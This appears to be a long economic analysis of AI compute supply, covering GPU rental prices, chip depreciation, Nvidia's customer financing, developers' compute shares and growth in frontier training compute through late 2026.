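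Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, several of which design their own chips, grew 71% over the year, while its sales to all other data-centre customers grew 195%, according to Tom's Hardware. Custom chips may explain part of the difference, but hyperscalers also rent Nvidia chips from neoclouds, whose purchases count as sales to other customers. Observer reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, partly because of sales of TPU systems. It also cites an investor who thinks Nvidia may lose some of the market for inference chips.

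Custom chips have not lowered Nvidia's prices, because Broadcom cannot meet demand for them. Buyers who want more computing power still have to go to Nvidia, which plans to raise prices in 2027. Pressure on Nvidia's margin should become visible once memory and wafers are no longer scarce, and the margin may well fall to the low 60s in percentage terms.

Nvidia's executives have argued that the price of a chip matters less than what the whole data centre produces. Huang said in 2024 that rivals' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. Taken literally, this is wrong for Google's TPUs. If the systems account for $40 billion of the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, a site with free chips would still cost $10 billion. It would do less work per dollar than one with Nvidia's chips only if the free chips did less than a fifth as much work per watt. In November 2025,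 after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, Nvidia publicly congratulated Google and described itself as "a generation ahead of the industry."

On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, Colette Kress attributed the expected dip in the company's margin to orders on old terms, according to *Nvidia Aktie*, a German account of the call. She does not seem to have given a specific answer about custom chips. But Nvidia's forecast of a 72% to 73% margin through January 2028 implies that it does not expect custom chips to force a price cut before then.

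## How prices, contracts and finance decide who gets the chips

Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. The hourly rent can rise or fall for years after the cloud company has paid for the chip.

### From purchase price to hourly rent

A company that buys a chip to rent it out has to earn back the purchase price, with interest, before the chip loses its value. The rent at which it breaks even is

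hourly rent = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs) ÷ hours rented per year

The capital charge works like a mortgage payment. It is the equal sum that, paid every year, repays the purchase price and interest by the end of the chip's life. For an all-in cost P, an interest rate r and a life of n years, it is

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The campus of 100,000 H100s described earlier cost $49,000 per chip, including servers, networking and buildings. Repaying that over five years at 10% interest costs about $12,900 per chip each year. A chip rented for all 8,760 hours of the year must earn $1.48 an hour to cover those repayments, before its owner pays for power and staff. If it is rented only 70% of the time, it must earn $2.11 per rented hour.

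Electricity adds little to the cost of an H100. The chip and everything around it draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Dylan Patel's estimate of $1.40 an hour is lower than $1.48 even though it includes running costs. If those costs come to 20 cents an hour, his figure implies an all-in price of about $40,000 per chip, which a large buyer might well have paid. The $49,000 also includes buildings, which last much longer than five years.

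The table shows how the capital charge per hour changes with the chip's life and the interest rate.

| Life of the chip | 5% interest | 10% interest | 16% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.05 | $2.25 | $2.49 |
| 4 years | $1.58 | $1.76 | $2.00 |
| 5 years | $1.29 | $1.48 | $1.71 |
| 6 years | $1.10 | $1.28 | $1.52 |

These interest rates are realistic. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt in late November 2026. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, faced a rate above 16% on its long-term debt in October, according to *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week The Beginning Of The End*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. If its chips last five years, CoreWeave would need about a third more rent than a company borrowing at the government's rate. The chip's life matters more. At 10% interest, halving it from six years to three raises the required rent by 75%.

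### H100 rents since 2023

The table uses figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Prices are in dollars per chip-hour, and the ranges cover the middle half of the market. On-demand chips come without a long commitment. The composite index averages prices across many clouds and gives extra weight to hyperscalers, whose prices are high.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
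|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

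Rents fell for more than two years as factories caught up with the first rush of demand and new cloud companies opened. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) counted more than 300 providers by the end of 2025. Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall further once Blackwell arrived.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of one-year GPU rental contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand grew because AI agents that write code and carry out other long tasks use a lot of inference. Anthropic, which sells one of the most popular coding agents, nearly tripled its annualised revenue in a quarter, to more than $25 billion. Image and video generation added to the demand.

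Supply also fell short. Memory prices rose sharply in January, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters. The AI laboratories, which usually sign contracts of four or five years, also began signing shorter ones. They renewed their H100 contracts too, so those chips did not return to the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

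The composite index barely moved during these months, even in March 2026, when on-demand H100s were unavailable. Clouds rarely change their posted on-demand prices, and when demand rises they run out of chips.

Other indices show rents rising through the summer. Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices, put the H100 at $2.36 in June 2025 and slightly under $2 at the start of 2026. By August it was close to $3, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The latest reading, from Ornn's index of completed trades, was $3.19 in late November, down 4.2% in a month. Waters (2026) reported this in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a newsletter strongly pessimistic about the AI boom.

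Different measures of H100 rental prices can't be combined into one series. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. List prices vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s listed from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at a hyperscaler.

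### What a rising rent on an old chip means

An old chip normally loses value when a better one comes out, because renters can get the same work done for less. Dylan Patel says that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. The actual contract price for an H100 in March 2026 was more than twice his 2026 figure.

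Renters even began to pay more for the same peak speed on the older H100 than on the newer B200. In January, Silicon Data put the B200's rental price at slightly under $5 an hour. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so renters paid about $2.20 for an H100's worth of speed on the B200 and slightly under $2 on the H100. By August the B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80, or roughly $2.40 to $2.55 for the same speed, while the H100 cost nearly $3. The most likely explanation is that many renters could not get B200s, though some may have preferred to keep software that already ran well on Hopper chips.

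Patel also argues that better models make every chip more valuable. An H100 can produce more and better text with a 2026 model than it could with GPT-4. Renters can therefore afford to pay more, but they only have to when chips are scarce. If chips were plentiful, competing owners would undercut each other until the rent approached their costs, however useful the models were.

By late November the market was easing for some buyers. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out chips and also runs its own Grok models, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November.

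According to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that doesn't need fast networks. He said large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but the distinction is important because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips at once. Cheap chips scattered over many small clusters can't replace them.

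### How many years a chip keeps its value

Cloud companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life when they calculate their profits. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius, another neocloud, uses four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. Amazon shortened its estimate from six years to five for some of its equipment in 2025. A cost of $49,000, spread evenly, is about $8,200 a year over six years and $12,250 a year over four. The choice changes reported profit but not how much money the company has.

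Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the chips last three years or less. In late 2025 he accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation and called it fraud. *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025) makes a similar argument from bitcoin mining. Mining machines had an economic life of about 16 months because more efficient ones kept replacing them, yet miners depreciated them over five years in their accounts.

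The comparison with Bitcoin mining is weak. Miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, and electricity is a large part of their costs, so an efficient new machine can make an old one unprofitable to run. An H100 rents for about $3 an hour and uses perhaps 11 cents of electricity in that time. The A100, a 2020 design, still rented for $1.04 an hour in late November 2026, so owners have no reason to switch either chip off.

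Rents in 2026 support the longer estimates. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found rents 9% to 143% higher than they would have been after a steady six-year decline. SemiAnalysis reports that customers renewed H100 contracts, some until 2028, at the price they had agreed two or three years before. Both firms benefit from a strong market, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals.

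The contract prices in the table allow a rough test. Suppose a cloud company paid $49,000 for an H100 at the start of 2023, rented it out on successive one-year contracts at the middle of the market range, and spent 20 cents an hour on running costs. At 10% interest, its income from the first three years would have been worth about $53,000. That is more than the chip cost, so the short chip life Burry assumes would not have hurt the company.

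A company that paid the same price at the start of 2025 depends much more on future rents. It would have rented out the chip for $1.95 an hour in the first year and about $2.08 in the second. To break even over five years, it would need an average of about $1.40 an hour from 2027 to 2029. If rents dropped to Patel's $0.70, it would lose about a quarter of its money.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the shortage will last. High rents in 2026 show that the pessimists were wrong about that year, but they don't show what an H100 will earn once new chips are plentiful. Contract rents fell about 21% a year from 2023 to October 2025, and that is the best available guide to a market with more supply. If rents fell at that rate throughout a chip's five-year life, its owner would need to charge $2.14 in the first year, excluding running costs, instead of a steady $1.48.

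A shorter chip life reduces the number of chips that cloud companies are willing to buy and makes lenders more cautious. It doesn't immediately raise rents during a shortage, because renters bid against each other whatever the owner's costs are, but once supply catches up, it determines how low rents can stay. At 10% interest, developers whose cloud providers had to recover their money in three years instead of six would get 43% less compute for the same capital charge.

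### Who gets chips when they are sold out

Nishball and colleagues find that Nvidia charges hyperscalers, neoclouds and governments similar prices for accelerators, even though some would pay much more than others. Nvidia therefore has to decide how many chips each customer gets, which is called allocation. It favours customers that order early and have buildings and power ready.

Cloud companies make similar choices among their tenants. Contracts of four to five years go mainly to AI laboratories, which rent clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) or more. The laboratories can influence the cluster's design, and the cloud company can use the contract to get a loan. Smaller AI companies usually sign for one to three years, and the remaining capacity goes to people who rent by the hour.

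Signing early can save a lot of money. At the middle prices for each month, a developer that signed a one-year rental for 10,000 H100s in March 2026 paid $57 million more than one that had signed in October. But long contracts aren't always cheaper than renting on demand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some companies paid more than the current rate to guarantee chips later.

Sellers also ask for money up front. The contract prices in SemiAnalysis' index are based on a 25% prepayment, and even AI laboratories have agreed to prepay more than 20% on long deals, which used to be unusual. Waters reports that Nebius expects prepayments to cover up to 85% of the $40 billion to $45 billion it plans to spend in 2027.

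A developer's credit can matter as much as its willingness to pay. Dylan Patel says cloud companies refused to sign new contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it had the money. They became eager again once it raised $110 billion.

Banks that lend to neoclouds prefer a hyperscaler to sign the contract with the neocloud and then rent the chips on to a laboratory, because the hyperscaler will almost certainly pay. The hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue in return. SemiAnalysis warns that lending could stop once hyperscalers can't back any more of these deals. CoreWeave can still arrange a $4.5 billion loan because Meta has agreed to rent the chips, even though CoreWeave's bonds yield about 18%.

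According to Waters, lenders were willing to lend 80% of a chip's value in the summer of 2026, but only 50% to 60% in the autumn. This reduced the value of chips that a neocloud with $1 billion of its own could buy from $5 billion to between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

Smaller clouds do pay more for networking. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia may charge a neocloud twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same switch. Hyperscalers have engineers who can build a network from cheaper parts, while neoclouds tend to buy Nvidia's complete package. In one comparison, the neocloud's network cost 94% more, which raised the cost of the whole cluster by 10%. This disadvantage is small compared with the difference between borrowing at 16% and at 5%.

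### How Nvidia finances its customers

Nvidia uses part of its profit to help customers buy or rent its chips. The simplest way is to buy shares in those customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's systems. AMD has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, but gives it warrants for AMD shares instead of cash.

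Nvidia also had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds in late 2026. Tom's Hardware explains that Nvidia sells them the hardware and then takes a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is $2 an hour. If the chip rents for $3, Nvidia gets part of the extra dollar. If it rents for $1.50, Nvidia makes up the missing 50 cents. The neocloud gives up some possible profit in exchange for an income that a bank will lend against.

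The largest commitments are guarantees, under which Nvidia might have to pay $118 billion on its partners' behalf. Of that, $105 billion supports PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Nvidia's maximum loss on the campus equals about five months of its profit at the latest rate. But the leases will outlast several generations of chips, so Nvidia is also betting that OpenAI will still be able to pay in the 2040s.

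Supporters can argue that this financing gives more companies access to chips. According to Waters, Nvidia says many customers are expanding too fast for their finances and credit records to keep up. If a guarantee lowers a neocloud's interest rate from 16% to 10%, the five-year capital charge on an H100 falls from $1.71 to $1.48 an hour. Developers can also rent from neoclouds instead of hyperscalers, some of which compete with them in AI. Nvidia benefits too, because neoclouds don't design their own chips.

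Critics reply that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of chips, using $40 that Nvidia invested in it. At a 75% margin, the chips cost Nvidia $25 to make, so it comes out $35 ahead even if its shares in the customer become worthless. Nvidia can therefore afford to support buyers that no bank would finance. It records the full $100 as revenue, so its sales may look stronger than they would without that support. If AI demand collapsed, Nvidia would lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

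This criticism is weaker when chips are scarce. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else for $100 in cash, so its support mainly changes who gets them. In a glut, the customer might not order the chips without Nvidia's money. The sums are also modest compared with sales. The $32 billion of neocloud agreements equals just over 25% of one quarter's revenue, and hyperscalers, most of which can fund their own purchases, bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products.

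Waters reports that by November 2026 Nvidia had reduced its neocloud agreements from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them take effect only if the neocloud finds financing and gets the chips running. At the same time, Nvidia started giving its most creditworthy customers up to a year to pay. Waters sees both changes as signs of weak demand. The stricter neocloud agreements could also mean that Nvidia no longer needs to take risks on weak customers when strong ones want its chips, but that doesn't explain why it would let the strong ones pay later.

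### Small developers and universities

Small buyers had the most trouble during the shortage. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. A one-year contract for 64 H100s would have cost about $1.3 million at the March price, with about $330,000 due in advance.

Amazon sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks, which buyers must pay for in full in advance. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised their price from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October 2026. At the new price, a $1 million research grant pays for about 168,000 chip-hours, or 19 H100s for a year. At the one-year contract price of $2.35 per hour, it would pay for 49. Even those 49 chips, at 40% utilisation, would perform only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, about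 1/800 of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

Older chips aren't better value. In late November, an A100 cost about a third as much per hour as an H100, but it has about a third of the 16-bit speed. SpaceX's price cuts should help small developers more than large ones, because the cuts apply to small clusters.

Some universities avoid market prices by running their own subsidised computers. One university in northwestern China charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an Nvidia 4090, a graphics card made for games, while a commercial platform charges 1.92 yuan, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. Researchers still have to share the university's chips, so a lower price can mean a longer queue.

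### China

In China, access depends more on American export rules than on price. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules in 2023 and April 2025 and loosening them somewhat later in 2025. Nvidia's latest sales forecast includes no data-centre accelerators for China. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The United States has also begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. H100s in China rented for up to 15 yuan (a little over $2) an hour in September 2026, which was not especially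 high, but they were hard to find. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, one customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server, well above the highest quoted rent of 87,000, and still found no chips. Huawei's accelerators fill only part of the gap. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

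## How much of the supply reaches the largest training runs

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a three-month delay, which leaves about 16 million in operation at that date. A six-month delay would leave about 12 million.

How much of this reaches a single training run depends on each developer's share and on how the developer divides it.

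### The largest developers' share

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 20% to 30% of the operational total, depending on the installation delay. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September and added Google's and Meta's AI laboratories. The table combines the updated estimates with 2024 estimates from Epoch AI's documentation, all in H100-equivalents.

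| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
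| All five | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | – |

The five developers had about 38% of the 16 million. Their computing power grew about fourfold during 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI, but they rent out much of it and use much of the rest for tasks such as choosing advertisements.

The OpenAI estimate is one of the more reliable, because OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and uses their power draw to convert gigawatts into chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 by typical chip rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

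Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's, suggests an even smaller fleet. Still, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

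The DeepMind figure depends heavily on guesswork. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. For Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI assumes about half of Meta's own chips, which is in line with outside analysts' 2025 estimate that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems. But Meta hasn't published the split, and Epoch AI's range for the laboratory's share is 33% to 80%.

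Nobody has published a comparable table for 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's new owner, $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. That deal moved a large amount of existing computing power from xAI to Anthropic without adding any new chips.

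### From a developer's chips to one run

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. The R&D share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Most R&D compute doesn't go into the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong. For each released model, Denain and Wu estimated the chip-hours used in training and multiplied them by a typical rental price. Final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic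 data and models that were never released.

All three shares are rough. MiniMax's depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12%. OpenAI's relies on projections that journalists saw in 2024 and on a guess about how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

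GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, compared with roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs.

Applying these shares to OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 gives a rough idea of what reaches the largest run.

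| Step | Share of the row above | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| In operation worldwide | – | 16 million |
| OpenAI | 11% (Epoch AI's range is 10–15%) | 1.74 million |
| Research and development | about 50% | 870,000 |
| Final training runs | about 10% (up to 23% at MiniMax) | 87,000 |
| Largest run | about 80% | 70,000 |

The last two shares are from 2024 and are averaged over a year. On these figures, the largest run gets about 0.4% of the world's computing power. To use the same amount of compute in four months, a run would need three times as many chips, or about 1.3% of the total. This fits Grok 4, whose cluster of about 200,000 chips was a little under 2% of the H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025.

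Developers differ a lot in how much of their compute they put into a single training run. OpenAI probably had about 200,000 H100-equivalents when it was training GPT-4.5, if its fleet grew steadily during 2024, so that run would have used 20% to 50% of them. The cluster for Grok 4 held most of xAI's chips. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model, on 32,000. A developer that wants a much larger run can therefore often move chips from other work without getting new ones, though this would leave less compute for its experiments and users in the meantime.

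### The record of frontier training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Grok 4 has the largest published estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, which implies growth of about fourfold a year between the two models.

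Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its competitors.

Outsiders know much less about the closed models of 2026. Their developers generally don't publish the number of chips, the length of the run, or the number of parameters and tokens, so outsiders can't use either formula for training compute. Epoch AI says its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the fivefold trend mostly describes earlier years.

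Two rough calculations suggest that the largest run of 2026 is likely to be between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though a developer that concentrated its chips as xAI did could have gone higher. Continuing the trend from Grok 4 to the end of the year gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running the 70,000 H100-equivalents in the table for a year at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic gives about 9 × 10²⁶, but this calculation uses OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which has grown a great deal since.

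### Growth from 2022 to 2026

The machines used for the largest training runs are easier to track than the runs themselves. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares three of these machines.

| Year | System | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | All-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells (OpenAI's site in Abilene) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

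By his figures, peak speed grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. He attributes a factor of about 1.4 a year to better price-performance and 2.35 to higher spending. The two factors multiply to only 3.3 because he has costs only for 2024 to 2026, when the machines grew more slowly than before. To match the four-year rate, spending would have to grow about 2.5 times a year.

More silicon accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and faster silicon for the rest. Counting two dies in each Blackwell package, the number of large dies grows from 24,000 to about 900,000, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the speed of each die grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Developers got most of the extra silicon by spending more, and the factories had to produce it.

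The extra silicon for the largest training runs can come from higher chip output or from a larger share of that output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share 1.5 times, so that company's compute would grow 3.4 times. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew 4.5 times and the world's grew about three times. OpenAI's share therefore grew 1.5 times, as projected, while the world's total grew faster than projected.

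Nesov doubts that the share is useful for forecasting, arguing that one company's budget and the world's chip output are nearly unrelated unless the share is extreme. That was a fair description of 2022, when a developer could multiply its orders without noticeably affecting the chip industry. It is less convincing for a developer with 11% of the world's operating chips in a year when suppliers are sold out. In such a year, OpenAI could keep growing this fast only by outbidding others for chips that already had buyers.

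### The largest sites

The site in Abilene, Texas, has come close to Nesov's 2025 projection. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, and expected it to reach a million in November. A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 Blackwells, the bottom of Nesov's range.

The timing fits less well. He expected the site to be able to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but a run of three and a half months that started in November would end in 2027. A run of that length on the chips Abilene had in May would reach only 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

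SpaceX reached Nesov's projected size sooner. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about 1.1 million for Colossus 2. But SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so the whole site was probably not available for one run.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 300,000 at Amazon's Indiana campus in June 2025 and 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The estimate uses only about ten observations, many from satellite images and building permits. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within plausible limits, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

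The computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3 times a year, more slowly than training compute, which has grown fivefold a year. Longer runs explain most of the gap, since training time has grown about 1.4 times a year and 3.3 × 1.4 is about 4.6. Smaller number formats could account for the rest. A training run can also use more than one site. Google trained the first Gemini models across several data centres, though slower links between distant sites make such runs harder.

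### Memory per rack and the size of a model

A developer with enough chips to train a very large model must also be able to serve it to users at a reasonable speed. That depends on how much memory each group of closely linked chips has.

To produce each token, the chips read the model's parameters from their HBM. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But a server handles many users at once, and their tokens together use nearly all the parameters. The memory also has to hold each user's cache of intermediate results from the text so far. The table uses the chip specifications given earlier and assumes that 4-bit parameters take up half of the memory.

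| | H100 server | GB200 rack | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accelerators | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Total HBM | 0.64 TB | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Parameters that fit | 0.64 trillion | 13.8 trillion | 20.7 trillion |
| Time to read them once | 12 ms | 12 ms | 6.5 ms |
| Training compute for a model of that size | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

The last row applies a rule of thumb from *Slowdown After 2028*. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters on each token, the best results for a given amount of compute come from about 120 training tokens per active parameter. Training compute is then 6 × 120 × (active parameters)², so it grows with the square of the model's size. A GB200 rack has about 22 times the memory of an H100 server, so it can hold a model about 22 times as large, which would take almost 500 times as much compute to train optimally.

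A model can also be too large for one server, in which case the operator splits its layers across several and every token passes through them in turn. The run on 100,000 H100s from the start of this report has a budget of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same rule, the best model for that budget has about 5.7 trillion parameters and needs nine H100 servers in a row. Reading the parameters takes 12 milliseconds on each server, so a user gets at most about nine tokens a second, unless the operator uses tricks such as guessing several tokens at once. One GB200 rack holds the whole model and can read it in 5 milliseconds.

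Until those racks arrived, a developer with 100,000 H100s had good reasons to train a smaller model than its compute allowed. It could train a small model for longer than is compute-optimal, which wastes some compute but makes the model cheap to run, or it could train the large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one. Rubin racks have only 50% more memory than GB200 racks, but that memory is much faster, so an operator can run a model across almost twice as many racks in sequence with the same delay.

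Data could become the tighter limit at this scale. A model that fills half of a GB200 rack would need about 207 trillion training tokens under the rule. Alibaba disclosed that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Nesov cites experiments in which repeating a dataset up to five times worked nearly as well as using new text, which would let 40 trillion tokens supply 200 trillion tokens of training. The experiments used far smaller datasets, and a commenter on his post doubted that the result holds at this scale.

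### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Its computing fleet was growing more than fourfold that year, yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that extra compute began to help most in post-training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training improves its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training far more productive by having a model reason through problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model that used to need $200 million of pre-training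 and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more time, experiments and problems to train on than OpenAI had, while Anthropic was ahead of it in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

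GPT-5 probably still took more total compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI used the new chips for experiments and for serving users. More supply leads to a larger final run only when that is the best use of the chips, and for most of 2025 OpenAI seems to have had better uses.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any large increase after that would require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless training data ran short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known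 run, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

### The pauses of 2026

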